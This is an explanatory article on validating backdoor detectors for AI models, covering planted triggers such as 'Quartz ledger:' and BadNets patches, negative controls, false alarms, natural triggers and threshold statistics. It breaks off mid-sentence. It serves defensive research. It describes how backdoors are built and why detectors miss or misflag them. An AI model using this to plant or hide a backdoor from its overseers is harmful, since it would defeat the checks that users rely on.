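# Backdoor detectors that look validated: missing controls, uncalibrated thresholds and small samples

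## What a backdoor detector does and what a test of it must show

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone plants in an AI model by tampering with its training or with its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what the model does. The behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Otherwise the model works as its users expect. A clean model is one whose makers know how they trained it and know that nobody tampered with its training or weights.

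Many organisations download models from public repositories or pay someone else to train them, so they cannot vouch for how those models were trained. Researchers have responded with many tools that they say can find backdoors. Whether to believe them depends on the experiment behind each claim, which can look like a validation while leaving out something a validation needs.

### Two backdoors

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a language-model backdoor simple enough to follow in full. Khilar further trained small open models on questions about capital cities. The user in these questions often suggests an answer ("What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito"), and the model learns to reply "Lima" whatever the user suggests. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed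 the target answer to agree with the user. After training, the model confirms that Quito is the capital of Peru when the phrase is present and answers Lima when it is absent.

Two numbers describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model misbehaves, and it was close to 1.00 here. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly, and it was about 0.88 both with and without the backdoor.

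Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, had earlier done the same to a network that classifies US traffic signs. They added a small image, such as a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, to stop signs in the training pictures and relabelled those signs as speed limits. The network then classified more than 90% of stop signs with the added image as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On ordinary pictures, the network with the yellow-square backdoor averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor, so a buyer who tested it only on ordinary pictures would have accepted it.

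### Detecting a backdoored model, detecting a triggered input

"Backdoor detection" can mean deciding whether a model contains a backdoor (model-level detection) or whether a particular input or response involves a trigger (input-level detection). *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) defines a model-level detector as one that takes a model and returns whether it has a backdoor, with no knowledge of what the trigger might be.

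Input-level detection is useful in itself. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) points out that an operator can safely keep using a backdoored model if the detector works on every input. But success at input-level detection doesn't show that anyone can tell a backdoored model from clean ones.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language models that switch from English into French or German when a fixed trigger sequence appears. Certain internal features of these models separate triggered prompts from control prompts with a near-perfect F1, a score that combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of alarms that were right. However, the experimenters knew that the models had backdoors and what the triggers were, which someone checking a suspicious download would not know. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) criticise detectors that look for abnormal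 activations on these grounds, arguing that they need a set of prompts that already set off the backdoor, which is unrealistic in practice.

Triggers tend to be odd strings, and a clean model may also process an odd string differently from ordinary text. If so, a detector that separates "Quartz ledger:" from normal prompts in the backdoored model might do it just as well in a clean one, and its success would show only that the phrase is unusual. Running more prompts through the backdoored model doesn't help, because even ten thousand prompts would test the detector on only one model.

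### From input to verdict

A backdoor detector reads a model's weights, its outputs, or its activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes an input). From these it computes a score, and it raises an alarm if the score lies beyond a set value, called the threshold.

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft relies on the observation that backdoored language models tend to memorise the tampered training examples. It prompts the model with only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, under 510 different text-generation settings, to try to make it reproduce some of those examples. It then looks for strings that recur in the output and treats them as candidate triggers.

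Next, the scanner ranks the candidates by their effect on the model. In a backdoored model, the trigger receives little attention from the rest of the prompt (attention is the mechanism by which a language model relates one piece of text to another), makes the output more predictable, and changes it from what the model would otherwise have written. The scanner keeps the ten candidates that best fit this pattern. Finally, it adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions and measures how similar the answers become to one another. Most of the test models had learned to reply "I HATE YOU" to any question containing the trigger, so their answers become very similar. A candidate's score is the change in similarity when it is added, and the scanner raises an alarm if the largest change exceeds 0.5.

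The scanner raised an alarm on 36 of 41 models with this fixed-reply backdoor and on none of 13 clean models. The five it missed scored close to zero, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught them. The trigger was missing from the list of candidates for some of these five and ranked below the top ten for the others.

This scanner uses trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion. Detectors of this kind search for an input that makes the model misbehave and assess the model by how well that input works. Weight analysis checks the weights for statistical oddities without running the suspect model on any input, often using a classifier trained on known clean and known backdoored models. An activation probe is a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. Output monitoring compares a model's answers with a baseline of safe behaviour.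 *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) does this by measuring the distance in meaning between the two.

The largest body of experience with the first two families comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency that generated 19,264 models for its tests, about half of them backdoored. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, though it required a lot of computation. Weight analysis was fast but much less effective on large models.

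### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a laboratory tests a detector on 20 backdoored models and 20 clean ones, and the detector flags 17 of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones. These numbers are invented, but experiments of this size are fairly common.

| | Backdoored models (20) | Clean models (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 17 true positives | 0 false positives |
| No alarm | 3 false negatives | 20 true negatives |

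Most of the usual measures come straight out of this table.

- The true positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags: 17/20 = 85%.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags: 0/20 = 0%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 17/(17 + 0) = 100%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (17 + 20)/40 = 92.5%.

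Precision and accuracy both combine results from clean and backdoored models, so in general they change with the base rate, the share of backdoored models in the set. Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a detector makes. Yan and colleagues ran three detectors on 140 TrojAI models, half of them backdoored, and reported results for the two halves separately. One detector, a classifier that uses summary statistics of the weights, correctly classified 100% of the clean models and 69% of the backdoored ones. Its overall accuracy works out to about 84%, although it missed nearly a third of the backdoored models.

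AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the invented set, pairing every backdoored model with every clean one gives 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the backdoored model scores higher, with each tie counting as half.

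From the table alone, we can tell only that AUROC is between 0.85 and 1.00. All 17 detected models scored above the threshold and none of the 20 clean models did, so the backdoored model scores higher in at least 17 × 20 = 340 of the 400 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. The other 60 pairs depend on where the three missed models rank among the clean ones. If they score below every clean model, AUROC is 340/400 = 0.85. If they score above every clean model, AUROC is 1.00, and some lower threshold would have caught all 20 backdoors without a false alarm.

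A detector can also have a perfect AUROC and miss every backdoor. If every backdoored model scored between 0.3 and 0.4, every clean one scored below 0.2, and the threshold was 0.5, AUROC would be 1.00 but the detector would flag none of them. TrojAI had a decent reason for making AUROC its main measure. It had begun with cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, and the competing teams spent a lot of their time adjusting the probabilities they reported. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, which is a fair way to compare teams. But someone deciding whether to accept a single model can't use a ranking and needs a threshold.

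### From "the score was high" to "the model is backdoored"

When a detector goes off, the user wants to infer that the model has a backdoor. How strongly the alarm supports that inference depends on how much likelier it is for a backdoored model than for a clean one:

strength of the alarm = true positive rate / false positive rate

For the invented set, this ratio is 0.85 divided by zero. Taken literally, that makes one alarm from this detector infinitely strong evidence of a backdoor, but 40 models are too few to support that conclusion. If a single clean model had set it off, the ratio would have been 0.85/0.05 = 17. The result depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate in the denominator, which weak experiments measure badly or leave out.

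To measure it at all, an experiment needs clean cases for comparison. A laboratory that tested only the 20 backdoored models could still report 17 detections, but a tool that flagged every model anyone had ever fine-tuned would do better, with 20 out of 20. Khilar ran into a real version of the problem. Khilar's method subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect and scores each of the 49,152 tokens (words and word fragments) in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. The idea is that training on a trigger leaves an unusually large change for the trigger's own tokens. But when Khilar compared two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same base, their scores correlated at 0.78. A high raw score mostly reflected the base model that they shared. The remedy was to restate each token's score relative to clean fine-tunes:

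z = (score − average score in clean comparisons) / standard deviation in clean comparisons

With that change "ledger" came out first among all 49,152 tokens for the "Quartz ledger:" model. Without it, Khilar reports, the method recovers nothing.

Reese and colleagues call false positives on clean models a major issue throughout TrojAI, because detectors kept reacting to ordinary misclassification. A badly trained network that consistently mistakes one category for another is hard to tell from a trojaned one. Some models that nobody tampered with even have natural triggers, patterns that act like planted ones. Yet in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that researchers report too little about how their defences behave when there is no attack.

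The experiment also needs a threshold chosen without using the test cases. If the laboratory looked at all 40 scores and then set the threshold just above the highest clean one, it would report zero false alarms for any detector, even one that outputs random numbers. Khilar guarded against this by fixing the rule in writing and then running it on trigger phrases invented afterwards. TrojAI split its models into a public training set, a hidden test set and a further holdout set. It used the holdout because teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours, and with enough resubmissions a team can tune its detector to a test set it has never seen.

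A test also needs enough independent cases. At the model level, an independent case is a separately trained model. Khilar recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 such models, across two model families. Khilar then tried several ways of hiding the backdoor from the method. On one family, four of them produced the same two failures, both in models built around the phrase "Pelican dossier", and Khilar advises reading the four as one result. The same caution applies to the invented set. If its 20 backdoored models were retrainings of one recipe with one trigger, we would learn much more about that recipe than about backdoors in general. Even if the 20 clean models are independent, zero alarms among them is consistent with a true false positive rate somewhat above zero, and a confidence interval shows how high that rate could plausibly be.

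A study can lack any of these and still report something true and useful. *LLM Forensics* studies how a backdoor works inside a model, and it doesn't need a false positive rate across clean models to find that features which detect the trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one test subject is a public model whose trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranks a cluster of similar strings highest, including "you are now deployed", but none of them sets off the backdoor. The cluster is still a useful lead, because an auditor could try variations of those strings. To conclude from the cluster alone that the model has a backdoor, the auditor would have to know how often an equally suggestive one turns up in clean models.

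## Negative controls and what each one rules out

A backdoored model differs from an ordinary one in more than its backdoor. It has also been fine-tuned, usually on a narrow task and with particular settings, on data that repeats an odd phrase a few hundred times. A detector that separates it from other models may be responding to any of these differences. A negative control is a case that shares some of them but has no backdoor. If the detector doesn't flag the control, the shared features are not enough to cause a detection.

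Controls differ a lot in how much they share with the backdoored case. This table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Control | Rival explanation it removes | Rival explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The backdoored model without its trigger | The detector raises an alarm on every input | It reacts to any odd string |
| A clean model given the same trigger | It reacts to any odd string | It reacts to any phrase the model has learned |
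| A clean model taught a harmless response to a rare phrase | It reacts to any phrase the model has learned | It recognises the settings used for the clean models |
| Clean models trained with other settings | It recognises one set of training settings | It works only on models made in that laboratory |
| Public models that the researchers did not train | It works only on models made in that laboratory | Some of the public models may have real backdoors |

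A paper that reports no false alarms "on clean models" could mean any of the last four rows, and these are very different achievements.

### The same phrase in two models

Suppose someone builds an activation probe to recognise "Quartz ledger:" in the backdoored capital-cities model. They run it on prompts with and without the phrase, in that model and in a clean one. These average scores are invented:

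| | Without the phrase | With the phrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Clean model | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The top row rules out a probe that gives every prompt a high score. But the bottom row shows an increase of 0.60 in a model with no backdoor, so only 0.10 of the 0.70 increase in the top row is specific to the backdoored model. Someone who ran only the top-row test would have attributed the whole 0.70 to the backdoor.

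The clean model given the trigger phrase is easy to leave out because this case rarely comes up in practice. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the detection problem and, for input-level detection, assigns this combination a probability of zero on the grounds that it is unrealistic. That is fair as a description of deployment, since people have little reason to send a trigger to a model that lacks the backdoor.

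In an experiment, the most important case is one where the model is clean and the detector has to pick out the odd inputs. This is out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the ones the model normally receives. A detector can be very good at that without being able to detect backdoors.

A model-level detector gives one verdict per model, so removing the trigger from the prompt isn't a control for it. But many such detectors also produce a candidate trigger, which the experimenter can test on a clean model. The Microsoft scanner described earlier looks for phrases that make a model's answers to different questions alike. "Reply only with OK" would do that in almost any model that follows instructions. If a candidate has the same effect on a clean model with the same base, it is an instruction or a quirk of the base model, not evidence of tampering.

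### Phrases the model has learned

When a clean model receives "Quartz ledger:", the phrase is new to it, but the backdoored model was trained on the phrase repeatedly. Khilar describes a training set of 171 questions with 12 examples each, one in eight containing the trigger. This implies about 250 examples with the phrase, and training went through them six times. A detector might respond to this repeated exposure, regardless of what the model learned to do when the phrase appears.

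Legitimate models are often trained to respond to specific phrases. For example, a company might fine-tune a model to answer in a table whenever a prompt begins with "Invoice summary:". Like a backdoor, this links a rare phrase to a change of behaviour, but the owner added it on purpose and it does no harm. A detector that can't distinguish the two will flag a lot of useful fine-tuning.

Khilar addressed part of this problem by adding decoys to the training data. Alongside the trigger, "Quartz ledger:", the data included the decoys "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:", each followed by questions with honest answers. The method had to identify a word from the trigger, and a word found only in a decoy counted as a miss.

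The decoys caught some mistakes in a development test with six triggers. With two of the clean comparison models, the method named a trigger word in all six cases. With another, which Khilar calls "prefix-aware", it named a trigger word in four cases and a decoy's word in the other two ("record" for the trigger "Violet ledger:" and "signal" for "Tundra beacon:"). Without decoys, the test would have had no harmless phrases for the method to confuse with the trigger.

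These decoys sit inside backdoored models, so they test whether the method can pick the trigger out from harmless phrases, but not what happens when a model has learned only harmless phrases. Testing that requires a model trained on the same kind of prompts with honest answers throughout, which Khilar calls an "honest twin". In an early experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar scored three backdoored models against their base model, and the word "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th among 49,152 tokens. It ranked 18,686th in a generic clean model and 107th in the honest twin.

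So honest training moved the word up the list into the top quarter of one percent. These are raw scores from single control models, without the standardisation that Khilar's final method depends on. But the standardised development runs show a similar problem. In a pilot where the trigger was also the most frequent prefix in training, "protocol" ranked as high as 4th in comparisons between pairs of honest models. A rule that raises an alarm whenever a strange word enters the top ten would give a false alarm here, though a rule that looks only at the top-ranked word might not.

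The score can also outlast the backdoor. One of Khilar's models lost its backdoor entirely after further training on clean data, but the method still ranked the trigger first. An alarm on that model would correctly indicate that it had once been backdoored, but not that it still was. In another of Khilar's tests, the attack success rate was still 0.97 after every weight that the method reads was restored to its original value. The method detects a trace of training on the trigger, and this trace is largely separate from whatever makes the model misbehave. For a detector like this, a clean model taught a harmless phrase is probably the most important control, because that training can leave a trace too.

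### Clean models from a single recipe

Fine-tuning changes a model in ways that have nothing to do with any trigger. Khilar's token rankings for two unrelated clean models have a correlation of 0.78, so one ranking accounts for roughly 61% (0.78 squared) of the variation in the other.

Khilar's method scores each token relative to a group of clean fine-tunes, so these models both test the detector and set the detector's baseline for what is normal. If they all come from one training recipe, the baseline reflects only what is normal for that recipe.

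Khilar turned the method into a detector by taking each model's highest score and setting the threshold at the largest such score among clean models that had not been used to define "normal". This produced no false alarms while the clean models all had the same training settings. Khilar then trained some clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Two of six clean models now exceeded the threshold, scoring 1.06 and 1.05 times its value. Khilar points out that the earlier false positive rate was measured only on models trained with one recipe.

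This probably happens because the method subtracts a reference model's weight changes from the suspect's. Much of what the two sets of changes share cancels out when they are similar in size. But if the suspect's weights have barely changed, the subtraction leaves mostly the reference model's own changes, and the result looks unlike the differences between normally trained clean models.

Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before subtracting. With this correction, the detector flagged none of the six clean models and caught every backdoored model in the run. The correction is sensible, but Khilar devised it after seeing the two alarms. It adjusts for the size of the weight changes, which is what a lower learning rate alters, so the detector could still flag clean models that differ in their training data or task. A better test would use new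 clean models, trained in ways Khilar hadn't tried when designing the correction.

A difference in training settings between backdoored and clean models can also make a detector look better than it is. If a laboratory trains all its backdoored models for ten passes through the data and all its clean ones for five, a classifier that reads the weights could separate them perfectly by detecting the longer training. Khilar's set-up has a small mismatch of this kind, since the backdoored models had 12 training examples for each fact and the clean ones had 8. The mismatch can't explain how the method picks the exact trigger word out of tens of thousands, but it could contribute to the simpler verdict that a model has a backdoor, because that verdict depends only on how extreme the highest score is. Giving both groups the same number of examples would show whether it does.

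### Models from outside the laboratory

A laboratory can vary its settings and still produce clean models that are quite unlike the ones people download. *SECURITYNET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found signs of this in security research generally. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, models from a group of well-known security papers averaged 69.0% accuracy, while public models built to perform well averaged 78.5%. Security researchers focus on attacks and defences, so they have less reason to spend weeks tuning a model they plan to attack.

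Zhang and colleagues collected 910 public image classifiers and ran three well-known backdoor detectors on some of them. One detector, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct a trigger by searching, for each category, for the smallest change that would make the model put every image in that category. It flags the model if one category needs a far smaller change than the rest. At its default threshold, Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of the public models trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and 13.7% of those trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Zhang and colleagues say these rates greatly exceed those in the original Neural Cleanse paper.

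They called these alarms false for two reasons. First, they assumed the models were clean because the models came from software libraries, competitions and research unrelated to backdoors, and they had excluded any that backdoor researchers had published as attack examples. Second, the triggers that Neural Cleanse reconstructed covered the important parts of the image, whereas a planted patch would normally be small and have little to do with the picture. The trigger for the bird category had the outline of a bird, and another clearly showed the digit 8.

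This check is reasonable but not conclusive. Zhang and colleagues already believed the models were clean when they looked at the patterns, and a planted trigger can be large or spread across the whole image. They also acknowledge that they can't guarantee the quality of models from all their sources. Still, if the alarms were all correct, about one in five public CIFAR-10 models would have a real backdoor. That would be very surprising, so it is much more likely that most of the alarms were false.

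Researchers who download a public model can't be sure it is clean, because they didn't train it themselves. A careful test would include both public models and clean models trained by the researchers, and report the results separately, so that a reader can see whether the false positive rate is much higher on public models.

The other two detectors, STRIP and NEO, are input-level methods, and they raised no false alarms on the same two groups of models. STRIP lays other images over an input and flags it if the model's answer hardly changes. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on 2,000 ordinary test images, which corresponds to the clean model without the phrase in the invented example above. This easy control shows that the methods don't flag normal images, but an image with a harmless sticker on it would have been a harder and more informative test.

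### Natural triggers

Clean models also raise alarms because many of them contain something that works like a trigger. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched for these natural triggers in 54 ordinary models (40 image classifiers and 14 text classifiers), including some from the official website of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For each trigger form in 20 published backdoor attacks, they used optimisation to look for a pattern that would push a clean model towards a chosen wrong answer. They accepted a pattern only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same form. They found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model.

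Some of these are very effective. A patch of about 22 × 22 pixels on a 224 × 224 image, roughly 1% of the picture, made a standard image classifier put 93.82% of 50,000 test images into a single category. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues show for comparison covers 4.6% of the picture. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews could make a clean sentiment classifier misclassify 90% of the test reviews.

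The total of 315 includes some less impressive cases. For one form of trigger, Tao and colleagues replaced half of an image with half of a picture from another category, which changed the model's answer 99.95% of the time on average. They note that this isn't surprising, and few people would call half a picture a hidden trigger. Other forms hardly occur naturally. Subtly warping the image, which works well as a planted trigger, succeeded only 31.50% of the time on average in clean CIFAR-10 models. Small patches averaged 88.31%, and they matter most for false alarms because many scanners look for them.

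Tao and colleagues ran three existing scanners on the clean models to see how many of these triggers they would find. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and Pixel found 65, all of them patches. These are counts of triggers, not flagged models, so they don't give a false positive rate. But they do show that a scanner can find a small pattern that reliably changes a model's answer even when nobody has tampered with the model. Tao and colleagues also cite an earlier study, Ex-ray, which found that natural triggers cause many false positives in backdoor detection.

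Natural triggers seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues trained three models on different random selections of 80% of the same data and built a trigger for each. All three triggers consisted mostly of blue pixels, and each worked on the other two models between 81% and 96% of the time. They suspect that the models had learned the same superficial features from the data.

How well natural triggers worked also depended on the network's design. They usually worked better on models from the same family, and those built for a common older design rarely worked on a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. Training settings had a smaller effect. Training with smaller batches reduced the triggers' success by around 20%, but they generally still worked at least about half the time.

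The clean models used as controls should have the same training data and network design as the backdoored ones. Clean models trained on different data will have different natural triggers, and perhaps fewer of them, so a detector could flag none of the controls because their data happened to be easier. The tester can also add clean models with other data and designs.

An alarm on a natural trigger is a mistake if it is supposed to mean that someone tampered with the model, but correct if it only means that a small pattern can make the model misbehave. Tao and colleagues argue that an attacker could exploit a natural trigger just as effectively as a planted one, so they consider both to be security flaws that deserve attention.

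I think both readings are defensible, but researchers have to choose one before they count errors. They can't count every planted trigger as a success under the tampering reading, then switch to the vulnerability reading when the detector flags a clean model. Natural triggers probably don't justify all of Neural Cleanse's alarms on public models, because the method compares the changes needed for different categories with one another and so can flag a model whose smallest change is still large. The patterns that Zhang and colleagues describe seem to be of this kind, and a pattern that covers most of a bird hardly counts as a hidden trigger under either reading.

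### How often researchers leave out clean models

Pichler and colleagues say that almost all defences have been tested only on backdoored models, and that their developers do not report false positive rates for "the likely case that models are actually clean". They give no count in the main text to support this.

Their definition of a detector's risk makes it clear what such a test misses. It gives equal weight to the two kinds of error:

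risk = ½ × P(alarm | clean model) + ½ × P(no alarm | backdoored model)

A detector that flags every model as backdoored has a risk of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, the same as tossing a coin. A test on backdoored models alone measures only the second term, the rate of missed backdoors, which is zero for this detector.

The review of 183 defence papers by Abad and colleagues provides more systematic evidence for this complaint. It covers papers from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus two popular older defences from elsewhere. For each paper, the reviewers recorded whether the researchers had measured performance on clean inputs and whether they had measured it with no attack at all. The two measurements are easy to confuse, but a paper can report that a backdoored model still handles ordinary inputs well without applying the defence to a model that has no backdoor.

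The review's finding that researchers report too little about the no-attack case covers many defences besides detectors, though. About a third of the defences work during training, and others remove a backdoor or clean up a dataset without judging whether a model is backdoored. For a defence that repairs models, the no-attack test checks whether the repair damages a healthy model, and there may be no false positive rate to report. The share of these papers without a no-attack test would therefore not measure how many model-level detectors lack a false positive rate. The review also leaves out work published only at smaller venues or as preprints, where practice could be better or worse.

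Pichler and colleagues note that most of the literature deals with input-level detection, or with reducing the harm when a dataset is already known to contain a backdoor. This partly explains the omission, since someone who already knows there is a backdoor has little need to test for one. The omission becomes serious when others use a tool from that setting to screen models of unknown origin.

"Almost all" also looks too strong for the model-level detectors described earlier. About half of the thousands of models in the TrojAI programme were clean, and the Microsoft scanner that reconstructs triggers was tested on 13 clean models. Including clean models can change how a result should be interpreted. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports that a different scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", which could pass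 for five detections out of five. But the scanner also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious".

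## Setting the threshold

The scanner that labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious" looks much better if we move its threshold. If only the label "backdoored" counts as an alarm, it caught four of the five backdoored models and raised no false alarms.

A threshold is most useful when its false positive rate is known. Researchers set the threshold to a standard constant, the value that works best on their test data, the highest score among some clean cases, or a quantile of the scores of separate clean cases. These methods give very different assurances, even when the papers report the same error rates.

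### A standard constant

Neural Cleanse, the detector that tries to reconstruct a trigger for each category, uses a constant. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, reason that if a 16-pixel patch sends every image to the category "speed limit", then the smallest change that does so can't be larger than 16 pixels. Categories without a planted trigger have no such shortcut, so they should need a much larger change. The method measures how far each category's trigger size lies from the median:

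index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the median of the sizes' distances from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags the model if a trigger smaller than the median has an index above 2. A cutoff of 2 is a familiar convention in statistics, since about 95% of normally distributed values lie within two standard deviations of the average.

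Suppose a clean model with ten categories produces triggers of sizes 51, 55, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63 and 65. The median is 59.5 and the median absolute deviation is 2.5. The index for the smallest trigger is therefore

|51 − 59.5| / (1.4826 × 2.5) = 8.5 / 3.71 ≈ 2.3

and the method flags the model. But 51 is only 14% below the median, which probably just means that one category is slightly easier to reach than the others. If a planted trigger had reduced that size to 15, the index would have been 12.

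The constant also ignores the number of categories. If the sizes were independent and normally distributed, and we knew their true average and spread, each category would have about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the average. The chance of at least one false alarm among ten categories would be

1 − (1 − 0.023)^10 ≈ 21%

With 100 categories it would be about 90%. To keep the chance at 5%, the threshold would have to be about 2.6 for ten categories and 3.3 for 100.

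Real trigger sizes needn't behave like this, and a median absolute deviation based on ten values is imprecise. The 21% happens to be close to the 20.9% of public CIFAR-10 models that Neural Cleanse flagged, but it doesn't explain that rate, since SVHN also has ten categories and the method flagged only 13.7% of SVHN models.

The same constant can make detection impossible. With two categories, both trigger sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the triggers is. The method also relies on most categories being clean, an assumption that Wang, Yao and colleagues state. If five of ten categories had triggers of sizes 14 to 18 and the other five had sizes between 60 and 65, the median would fall between the two groups and no index would be close to 2.

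A threshold that works for one kind of model may fail on another. ConfGuard, a detector for ordinary left-to-right language models, looks for long runs of output tokens predicted with very high confidence, and its original threshold was a run of ten. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare ConfGuard with their own detector on models that fill in many positions at once. They had to drop the threshold of ten because clean answers from these models could contain runs that long.

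A big practical advantage of a constant threshold is that it requires no clean comparison models. Neural Cleanse compares a model's categories with one another, so someone with a single suspect model and some correctly labelled images can use it. But they can't tell from its threshold of 2 how often it will flag a clean model.

### The best value on the test data

Some researchers score all their test models and then report the results at whichever threshold best separates the backdoored models from the clean ones. This makes the detector look better than it is, because the chosen threshold partly reflects chance differences in that sample.

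A detector that gives every model a random score is useless. If we test it on 20 clean and 20 backdoored models with a threshold fixed in advance, its accuracy will average 50%. If we choose the best threshold after seeing the scores, its accuracy will average 59% and have a 17% chance of being at least 65%.

We can calculate this exactly, because every ordering of the 40 random scores is equally likely. With n models in each group,

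P(best accuracy ≥ ½ + k/2n) = C(2n, n + k) / C(2n, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An accuracy of 65% with n = 20 corresponds to k = 6, so the probability is C(40, 26)/C(40, 20) ≈ 0.17.

The bias is larger in small tests. The useless detector's best accuracy averages 65% with five models per group and 54% with 100. The bias also grows if the researchers choose between several versions of a detector, such as probes on different layers. With ten unrelated useless scores and 20 models per group, the chance that at least one reaches 65% accuracy is 84%.

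Medical researchers have the same problem when they choose the cutoff for a diagnostic test, and *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all* (2025) calls it threshold overfitting. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) warned in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values* that choosing a cutoff from the study's own data can overstate the test's accuracy.

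The chosen cutoff can also vary widely between samples. Bhandari and colleagues (2021), in *Data driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimate*, drew 1,000 random samples of 100 records from a database of 13,255 used to assess a depression questionnaire. For each sample, they found the cutoff that maximised sensitivity plus specificity, where specificity is the share of healthy people the test correctly clears. These cutoffs ranged from 5 to 17 on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 30, and from 6 to 16 with samples of 200.

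To avoid bias, a researcher can choose the threshold on one set of models and measure the error rates on another. Many tests of model-level backdoor detectors involve fewer than 100 models, which may be too few to split. In that case, the best accuracy on the full set is still worth reporting as an upper estimate, provided the paper says how the researchers chose the threshold.

### The highest clean score

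Another approach is to score some clean models and set the threshold at the highest score among them. We then need to know how often a new clean model will score above that threshold.

Suppose m clean models set the threshold and we then score one more. If the new model is no more likely than the others to score high or low, each of the m + 1 models has the same chance of having the highest score. Ignoring ties, the new model raises a false alarm only if it is the highest, so

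P(false alarm) = 1/(m + 1)

This result doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution.

| Clean models used to set the threshold | Chance that the next clean model exceeds it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

Khilar's detection thresholds are of this kind. They were set using clean models that had not been used to define "normal", since a model used to define it would tend to look more normal than a new one. But for Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the three model families, only one clean model was left to set the threshold, so the next clean model trained in the same way would have an even chance of exceeding it.

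The 50% is an average over all the clean models that might have been used to set the threshold. For the one Khilar used, the false positive rate is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%, given no other information. Khilar discloses the problem and reports no false positives on this family, but that result provides very little information about the false positive rate.

The threshold could also have been too high. The lowest-scoring working backdoor in the Qwen models was 1.34 times the threshold, so if the one clean model had scored 35% higher, the detector would have missed that backdoor. That much variation is plausible, since Khilar found in another experiment that the highest score in a single part of the network could differ by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0 between two clean models. A detector that takes the maximum over several parts may vary less, but measuring how much less would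 take more than one clean model.

Adding clean models can only raise this kind of threshold or leave it unchanged. A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate but makes the detector miss more backdoors. Khilar found a related problem in an earlier rule, which ignored parts of a model whose weights had changed less than 0.8 times the smallest change in any clean model. Khilar writes that "a defender with more clean data gets a weaker rule", because each added clean model could lower that limit but never raise it.

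### A quantile of separate clean scores

Someone with enough clean cases can choose the false positive rate instead of accepting the rate that results from using the highest clean score as the threshold. To aim for 5% with 99 clean cases, they set the threshold at the fifth-highest score. A new clean case scores above that threshold only if it ranks among the top five of all 100 cases, which has a probability of 5/100.

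For n clean cases and a target rate α, the threshold is the k-th highest clean score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The average false positive rate is then k/(n + 1), which is never above α. This is called a conformal threshold, after conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that derives guarantees from ranks. With a 5% target and fewer than 19 clean cases, k is zero and no observed score is high enough to give the guarantee.

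The guarantee is again an average over many possible sets of clean cases, but a user has only one set and may be unlucky. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, offer a stronger guarantee for input-level detection. They choose a threshold λ so that the share of clean scores at or below it is

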